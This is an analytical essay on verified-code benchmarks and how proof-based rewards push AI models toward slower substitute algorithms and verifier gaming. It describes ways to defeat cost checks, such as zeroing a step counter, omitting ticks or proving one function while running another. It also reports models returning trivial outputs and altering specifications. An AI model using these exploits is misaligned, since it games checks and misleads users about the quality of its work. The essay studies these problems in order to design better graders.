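The model can get around this check because it writes the line that increases `steps`. It can submit the scan, set `steps` to 0 and leave it there. The postcondition then requires only 0 ≤ L(|a|), which is always true. Dafny accepts the file, and the proof contains no `assume` or other forbidden keyword.

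The same problem affects a more polished design for Lean. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *CSLib*, propose a library of verified computer science whose type `TimeM` pairs a result with the time spent computing it. The programmer adds a tick to each operation that should be counted, and combining two computations adds their times. Their example is a merge sort with one tick per comparison and a theorem that sorting n elements takes at most n⌈log n⌉ comparisons. They acknowledge that a user could accidentally misplace ticks, and a model has an incentive to omit them if that helps get its proof accepted.

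The grader can control the counter by hiding the data behind a function that counts each access. The counter then goes up whenever the program reads a list element or compares two of them. This is enough for binary search, but it doesn't count any other computation. An exhaustive search for munkres could copy the n² matrix entries once and then try all n! assignments on its own copy, with only n² counted reads.

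To count everything, the grader has to fix the language the model writes in. Firsov (2026), in *Order Maintenance in Worst-Case Constant Time, Verified*, does this for a data structure that keeps a sequence and supports inserting elements, deleting them, and checking which of two comes first. The program is written in a small language whose interpreter, defined in Lean, counts every assignment, memory access, branch and call. Firsov points out that ordinary Lean code with ticks could hide a list traversal in a helper function, and only a careful reader would notice. A program in the small language cannot compute anything outside the interpreter. To trust the count, a reader can check the interpreter and its expression evaluator, which total 171 lines.

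This machine treats arithmetic on numbers of any size as one step, which would make the problem easy, because a program could give elements ever longer labels and never run out. Firsov therefore also proved that after t operations no number has more than about 128 log₂ t bits, plus a constant. Without such a theorem, a model could meet the step limit by doing a great deal of work in a few operations on enormous numbers.

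### What a proved bound costs

Firsov's development has about 78,000 lines of Lean. For the functional version of the algorithm, the correctness proof takes 8,421 lines and the cost proof about 29,000. Correctness is easier to prove partly because that version would rebuild the entire structure if it ran out of labels. The correctness proof allows for this slow rebuild, and only the cost proof shows that it never happens. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra helped with the design, the proofs and the code, so current models can produce proofs of this kind under expert direction. But this is a research project about one difficult algorithm, whereas a logarithmic bound for binary search adds only a few lines.

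A proved bound may also be a poor guide to actual speed. Firsov proved that every operation takes at most 1,133,561,742 steps, while the largest count in the tests was about 310,000. *CrossCheck I* (2026) presents a logic for proving cost bounds and a verified checker for them. It assumes that "one unit of cost takes one unit of time" on the machine, rather than proving it.

Specifying the cost of existing software requires deciding what counts as a step. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, say that formal cost specifications would need "a cost model the source repositories do not provide". The choice matters for sortedcontainers, the repository where GPT-5.5 replaced binary search with a scan. If only comparisons count, the reference implementation meets a logarithmic bound and the scan doesn't. If following a link in a Lean list also counts, the reference may fail the bound too, because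 its binary search works on a linked list.

None of the benchmarks discussed here scores a proved bound on running time. Lean also has little earlier work to build on, since Barrett and colleagues know of only one previous systematic effort to formalise algorithmic complexity in it. They plan to add explicit machine models and models that count queries to the data, which would give graders a shared starting point.

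### Running the program against the clock

VeriContest includes a time limit on large inputs, which needs no cost model. Its 1,006 problems come from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces and have an average of 246 tests each, some random and some designed to be difficult. A program must pass every test within one second. The reference programs also met the sites' own limits on time and memory.

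In the full task, the model receives only a plain-language description and writes the specification, the program and the proof. A solution counts if the specification passes its own checks, the program passes the timed tests and Verus accepts the proof. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 solved the most, 68 problems (6.76%), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 3.68%.

Speed was probably not the main obstacle. When GPT-5.5 had to write only the program, 97.51% of its solutions passed the timed tests. The pass rate fell to 84.49% when the model also received the formal specification, and to 77.44% when it received the specification alone. Some of the additional failures could be slow programs modelled on the specification, but Xie and colleagues report that models commonly copied proof-only number types into the executable code, which then didn't compile. The full-task score combines all the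 checks, so it doesn't show how many verified programs were too slow.

A one-second limit catches some substitutions much more reliably than others. The following estimates assume a billion simple steps per second:

| Substitute | Test input | Approximate time | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive assignment | 15 workers | 22 minutes | Yes |
| Insertion sort | 100,000 items in reverse order | 5 seconds | Yes |
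| Union-find with neither precaution | 100,000 lookups at the end of a 100,000-item chain | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Union-find with union by size only | One million lookups among 100,000 items | At most 0.02 seconds | No |
| Linear scan for binary search | One search of 100,000 items | 0.0001 seconds | No |

The last case resembles a problem Xie and colleagues present, which asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list of at most 100,000 elements. Their solution uses two binary searches, but a scan would also finish well within a second. The grader could detect the scan by timing a million searches of the same list, which would take up to 100 seconds with a scan and about 0.02 seconds with binary search. The test's designer has to anticipate the scan, just as the designer of the union-find test has to order the merges so that they produce a long chain.

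Firsov's timing results depend heavily on the workload. A simpler algorithm, whose insertions are fast only on average, took 0.54 microseconds per random insertion, while an unverified native version of the new algorithm took 1.00. When the insertions were clustered in one place, the simpler algorithm still had the lower average, but its slowest repeatable insertion took about 5 milliseconds, 800 times as long as the new algorithm's. The simpler algorithm would therefore do better on a test of average speed with either workload. Timings also vary for reasons unrelated to the program. Only one of three identical runs of the native version had a 92-millisecond pause, so a strict time limit could reject a good program.

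The grader must also check that the program it times is the one the model proved correct. The dijkstar trick in Vero, where the proof is about one function and the computer runs another, would pass both a proof check and a timed test. Vero's developers note that stronger specifications can't prevent this trick.

Timed tests are still the easiest of these checks to add, because they don't change the specification or the proof. The model has to prove a reasonably fast program correct, which may be easier than the VeriContest scores suggest. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents have since proved every theorem in the benchmark in Lean, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark supplied the code, which had already met the programming sites' time limits.

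## What rewarding accepted proofs encourages

A benchmark can make slow programs fail by requiring a proved bound on running time or by timing them on tests. Most of the benchmarks discussed here do neither, so a model succeeds once the verifier accepts its proof, and the program that is easiest to prove has the best chance. This leads models to substitute simpler algorithms even if they aren't trying to avoid the harder one. Training on the same reward should strengthen the effect, but this is an inference, because the training studies discussed below don't report which algorithms their models chose.

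### What each task asked for

| Case | Algorithm requested? | Instructions | Score of the substitute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoVeri | Yes, in tasks that name one | Write and prove the code; don't bypass the compiler | Passes the verifier, fails the judge | Path compression in the one reported example |
| Vero: munkres and sortedcontainers | No | Function signatures and specifications | Full credit | Practical use beyond about 15 workers; logarithmic search |
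| Vero: linked_list and sequences | No | Function signatures and specifications | Full credit | None shown |
| Djinnlang | No | Specification and proof guide, then a request for more speed | Accepted, then timed | Up to 368 times slower than the other agent's program |

Zhao and colleagues judge algorithm substitution more harshly than Ye and colleagues do, although their example loses less speed. They describe models as gaming the verifier, but their only example, union-find without path compression, can still be fast enough for most purposes. In Vero, Ye and colleagues accept an exhaustive search that would take decades for twenty workers.

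In *sequences*, it isn't clear that the algorithm changed. GPT-5.5 had to write the repository's merge sort function, and it did so by calling Lean's merge sort. It avoided writing and proving the algorithm itself, but the user still gets a merge sort.

### Gaming or a valid solution?

Zhao and colleagues have a strong case when the task names an algorithm. Someone who asks for Edmonds-Karp and receives a brute-force search hasn't received what they asked for, even if the proof is valid. AlgoVeri is also meant to measure whether models can verify difficult textbook algorithms, and it would measure something easier if it gave credit for a bubble sort on a quicksort task.

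They go further than this argument supports when they write in a table caption that the judge filters out "trivial or incorrect algorithms that bypass specifications". A bubble sort with a valid proof is correct and satisfies its specification.

Vero's view can be defended by treating the specification as a contract. An agent that proves all 19 specifications of munkres has met every written requirement, and penalising it for missing an unwritten one would blame it for the task writer's omission. Ye and colleagues describe the exhaustive search as "close to a transcription of what the specifications assert", which makes it easy to understand as well as to prove. A user who needs speed can ask for it, or use the simple program as the starting point for a faster one.

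Even so, they don't claim that a substitute is as good as the original. They say the sortedcontainers program is not a drop-in replacement for the library.

Most of the disagreement comes from whether the task specifies an algorithm. If AlgoVeri included the assignment problem with the instruction "implement the Hungarian algorithm", its judge ought to reject the 164-line program that received full marks in Vero. If Vero included a sorting function with no instruction about method, a bubble sort with a valid proof would get full credit.

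People would still disagree somewhat about what a task implies. The name *munkres* refers to a version of the Hungarian algorithm, and a programmer asked to port Sorted Containers would probably assume that searches should stay fast.

If the task names an algorithm, a model that uses a different one has failed to follow instructions, whatever the cause. Calling the substitution gaming also makes a claim about the model's purpose, which AlgoVeri's scores can't establish.

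### How substitutes become common without intent

Suppose a model makes 1,000 independent attempts at a task that asks for a hard algorithm. In 100 of them it writes a simpler one, and the verifier accepts 60% of those, or 60 programs. The other 900 attempts use the requested algorithm, and the verifier accepts 5%, or 45 programs. Of the 105 accepted programs, 57% are substitutes, although the model wrote a substitute in only 10% of its attempts. These rates are invented, but the calculation works for any others. If q is the share of attempts that use the simple algorithm, and p_simple and p_hard are the two acceptance rates, then the share of substitutes among accepted programs is

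q·p_simple / (q·p_simple + (1 − q)·p_hard).

The effect in this example comes from the verifier, which accepts simple programs 12 times as often as the others. The model hasn't been trained on proofs, and its choice of algorithm needn't depend on which is easier to verify. Even if the verifier accepted simple programs only 3.5 times as often, they would go from 10% of attempts to 28% of accepted programs. That is also the share of Gemini 3 Flash's verified Dafny programs that AlgoVeri's judge rejected.

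Repeating the task until a program verifies doesn't make substitution less likely, as long as the attempts are independent. The first accepted program is still a substitute 57% of the time. Getting any accepted program takes about 10 attempts on average, while getting one that uses the requested algorithm takes about 22. A user who pays for every attempt therefore has a reason to stop at the first accepted program.

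Proofs can take far more resources to generate than the program they verify. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes using the proof assistant Rocq to build a small SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. He wrote the specifications and left nearly all the code and proofs to a coding agent. He usually used up his weekly allowance in under two days of work, and he guesses that the proofs took about a hundred times as many resources to generate as the program.

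### What reinforcement learning would add

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that it produces highly rewarded outputs more often. With a reward of 1 for an accepted program and 0 for anything else, the average reward in the example is

J = q·p_simple + (1 − q)·p_hard.

Write the model's preference for the simple algorithm as the log-odds θ = ln(q / (1 − q)). The effect of a small change in that preference is

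dJ/dθ = q(1 − q)(p_simple − p_hard).

With the same invented acceptance rates, this slope is 0.005 when the model uses the simple algorithm in 1% of attempts, 0.050 at 10% and 0.138 at 50%. Training therefore favours the simple algorithm weakly at first, most strongly when both algorithms are equally common, and weakly again when few faithful attempts remain. If the model never tries the simple algorithm, the slope is zero and training does not encourage it.

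A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the effect easy to see. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used a variant of it to train a model on Dafny, with eight attempts per task. GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose seven of the eight attempts use binary search and fail, and the eighth uses a linear scan and verifies. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so A is about 2.6 for the scan and about −0.4 for each binary search. The update discourages binary search, even if some of those attempts were missing only one invariant.

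Another method keeps the accepted programs and trains the model to imitate them. If the model then produced substitutes in the same proportion as its training data, and the acceptance rates stayed the same, substitutes would grow from 10% of attempts to 57% after one round, 94% after two and 99.5% after three.

Real acceptance rates wouldn't stay fixed, because training can also make the model better at proofs. If it learned to prove the hard algorithm as reliably as the simple one, p_simple − p_hard would be zero and training would no longer favor the simple one. But the model may switch to the simple algorithm before it learns to prove the hard one. At the start of the example, about 31% of groups of eight would contain an accepted program with the requested algorithm. Once substitutes made up 94% of attempts, only about 2% of groups would, leaving few successful examples of the harder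 proof to learn from.

### How accurate would a judge have to be?

A developer could give the reward only to programs that pass both the verifier and a judge like AlgoVeri's. Suppose the judge never rejects a faithful program and catches a fraction c of the substitutes. The simple algorithm still earns more on average as long as

(1 − c)·p_simple > p_hard.

If the model's proofs are accepted 60% of the time for the simple algorithm and 5% for the requested one, substitution is rewarded more often until the judge catches about 92% of substitutes. A judge that caught half would leave the simple algorithm with a 30% chance of reward, still six times that of the requested one. If the model could prove the requested algorithm 30% of the time, however, catching half would be enough to remove the advantage. Improving the model's ability to prove the requested algorithm therefore reduces the share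 of substitutes the judge has to catch.

Subtracting points for a caught substitute also lowers the share of substitutes that the judge has to catch. With a penalty of 1, that share would be about 46% in the original example. The penalty would also apply to any faithful program that the judge rejected by mistake.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use penalties this way against other kinds of cheating in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification scores below an honest partial proof. One that assumes what it should prove scores lower still, below submitting nothing. Their checks compare the specification with the original and look for forbidden constructs. A check on the algorithm would probably need a language model, and it might catch a smaller share of substitutions as training continues. Ma and colleagues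 warn that training against a learned reward tends to produce outputs that score well without being correct. A model trained against an algorithm judge could likewise learn to write the substitutes that the judge misses.

### Training runs with verifier rewards

Tan provides the closest evidence of what such training does in practice. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 618 programming exercises translated into Dafny and tested it on 265 others. A verified program with an unchanged specification earned 1 point, and a program that only compiled earned 0.1. The average score on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Because compiling alone earned partial credit, a final score of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified.

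Tan examined the outputs for five test tasks and found that the programs had become short and settled into repeated patterns. One task, about packing cowbells, required only a result of at least 0, and the model returned 0. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, and the model called a function in the specification that already computed the answer as a·b − a − b + 1. He concludes that the model earned its reward "without synthesizing the intended algorithm".

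In both examples, a model under training converged on a very short program that the verifier accepts, though neither program replaces a fast algorithm with a slow one. The cowbell program exploits a weak specification and gives wrong answers, while the farm program copies a formula that is already a good way to compute the result. If a specification contained a slow definition, such as the recursive Fibonacci function, copying it would earn the same reward.

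Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate tasks from the vericoding benchmark on difficulty, how faithfully the specification expressed the problem, and how much of the solution it revealed, and kept 1,149 of them. Training on these tasks, with several attempts and verifier feedback, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. The filter removes many tasks where returning 0 satisfies the specification, but a slow program can still satisfy a faithful specification. Tan's definition of hacking covers only altered specifications and forbidden constructs, so it excludes algorithm substitution.

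Ma and colleagues trained larger models with a more detailed reward. They made two tasks from the programs in DafnyBench. In annotation repair, the model receives the program and writes only the proof. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the proof. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks each model verified. Ma and colleagues did not train the Claude models.

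| Model | Repair, before | Repair, after | Code generation, before | Code generation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 53.2 | 43.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 | 51.6 | 41.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.4 | 76.7 | 66.1 | 93.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | – | 92.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | – | 97.6 | – |

Before training, the largest Qwen model had nearly equal scores on the two tasks, but after training it scored 17 points higher on code generation. This is surprising because code generation requires the program as well as the proof. Training may have taught the model to write programs that were easier to prove than the originals, much as agents did in Vero when they could write their own code.

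The gap between the code-generation and repair scores could have other explanations. The team trained a separate model for each task, and the code-generation model had help from another model that specialised in proofs. Without that help it scored 88.7%, still 12 points above the repair score. The smaller Qwen models show no comparable gap, and a program that is easier to prove isn't necessarily slower. Telling these explanations apart would require reading or timing the programs, and the main results include neither check.

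Two features of this training could weaken the incentive to write simple programs. The first is partial credit for each part of a proof that the verifier accepts. A complete proof earns 3 points, and an honest incomplete one earns between 0 and 1. If failed attempts with either algorithm averaged 0.7 points, the simple algorithm's advantage in the invented example would fall from 1.65 points to 1.27. Partial credit also lets the model learn from a group in which every proof failed. In the study's comparison, training with an all-or-nothing reward reached 71.0% on code generation, against 93.5% with partial credit.

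The proof specialist also helps, because it keeps the submitted program and rewrites only the proof. A model that has written the harder algorithm can then succeed even if it can't finish the proof itself. If a specialist completed a tenth of the failed proofs for both algorithms in the example, substitutes would make up 33% of accepted programs instead of 57%. In the study, the specialist raised the verified share from 61.9% to 72.3% across the held-out attempts in which its version was checked.

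Ma and colleagues also trained a model to fix issues in real Python projects, with a reward that combined a proof about the required behaviour with the projects' hidden tests. Developers could add a time limit to tests like these and reward slow programs less.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to a task where algorithm substitution can't arise, because the models receive a Dafny program and write its specification. The corresponding shortcut would be to write a specification too weak to constrain the program much, so the paper also measures how strong the specifications are compared with a reference.

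The main results of these three studies don't include how the choice of algorithm or running time changed during training. The claim that proof rewards increase substitution is therefore based on the calculation of incentives and the short programs in Tan's sample.

### Selection, habit or deliberate choice

An accepted substitute program could come from selection among attempts, a habit learned in training, or a deliberate choice to make the proof easier, and it looks the same in each case.

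To measure selection, researchers would have to identify the algorithm in every attempt, including those the verifier rejected. If substitutes were rare among all attempts but common among accepted ones, selection would explain the difference. AlgoVeri reports the judge's verdicts only for accepted programs.

Selection should also produce more substitutes where the requested algorithm is harder to prove. The results for GPT-5.3 Codex fit this prediction. In a single pass, the judge rejected five of its 38 verified programs in Dafny (13%) and nine of 18 (50%) in Lean, where proofs usually take more work. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, the judge rejected a higher share in Dafny than in Lean. In both comparisons, the tasks solved in Dafny differ from those solved in Lean, and some of the rejections may be for bypasses or library calls rather than substitution.

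Selection among finished runs can't fully explain the munkres result. Three of Vero's four agent configurations submitted the exhaustive search in their only code-and-proof run, so the simple program was common among all the runs, not just the successful ones. An agent could still have tried and abandoned the Hungarian algorithm during its 90 minutes, although Vero's timing data suggest that agents usually settle on an implementation early.

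Showing that a model learned a habit from proof rewards would require comparing the same model before and after that training, and none of the cases includes that comparison. A habit could also come from ordinary training data, since many introductory examples of union-find leave out path compression. Asking for the program without a proof would help too. If the model wrote a linear scan whether or not it had to write a proof, the difficulty of the proof probably wasn't the reason. GPT-5.5 passed VeriContest's timed tests on 97.5% of problems when it wrote only the code, so it doesn't generally write slow programs, at least for programming competitions, where speed is an obvious concern.

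P³'s instructions tell the agent to compare plans and pick the one that needs the least proof. On the red-black tree task, the agent considered the usual deletion algorithm before choosing to rebuild the tree. This shows that a current model can deliberately choose an easier proof over the usual algorithm when told to, but not that the agents in AlgoVeri or Vero did so unprompted.

The models' written reasoning could provide evidence, but neither Zhao and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues quote any. Vero reports that GPT-5.5 named its replacement for binary search `linearBisectLeft`, although "bisect" means to cut in half. The name suggests that the model recognised it was swapping the library's binary search for a linear one, but doesn't show why it made the change.

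Some of Vero's agents also left draft files, which could show whether they tried the harder algorithm first. Claude Opus 4.8 left such files in 32 of its 86 runs. GPT-5.5 at its higher setting, which made half of the documented substitutions, left them in only two runs. Models trained like those of Yan and colleagues would produce no written reasoning to examine, because the team removed it from training. Even when a model does write out its reasoning, the reason it gives may not be what determined its choice.

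Spiwack writes that his coding agent will "mess up algorithmic features of a function if it helps it prove something". He also reports that it altered specifications, assumed lemmas it should have proved, and once duplicated his whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. This is one person's experience with one project, and he doesn't describe a specific algorithm that the agent replaced. He also complains that coding agents write slow code in general, which would suggest habit rather than an attempt to make proofs easier.

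Researchers could test for deliberate choice, without relying on anyone's account of the motive, by giving an agent the sortedcontainers task twice, once as it stands and once with a proved lemma containing the window invariant for binary search. If the agent wrote a scan in the first version and binary search in the second, the difficulty of the proof would be a likely cause of the scan. The lemma might also remind the agent of binary search, so a third version should mention the algorithm without helping with its proof.
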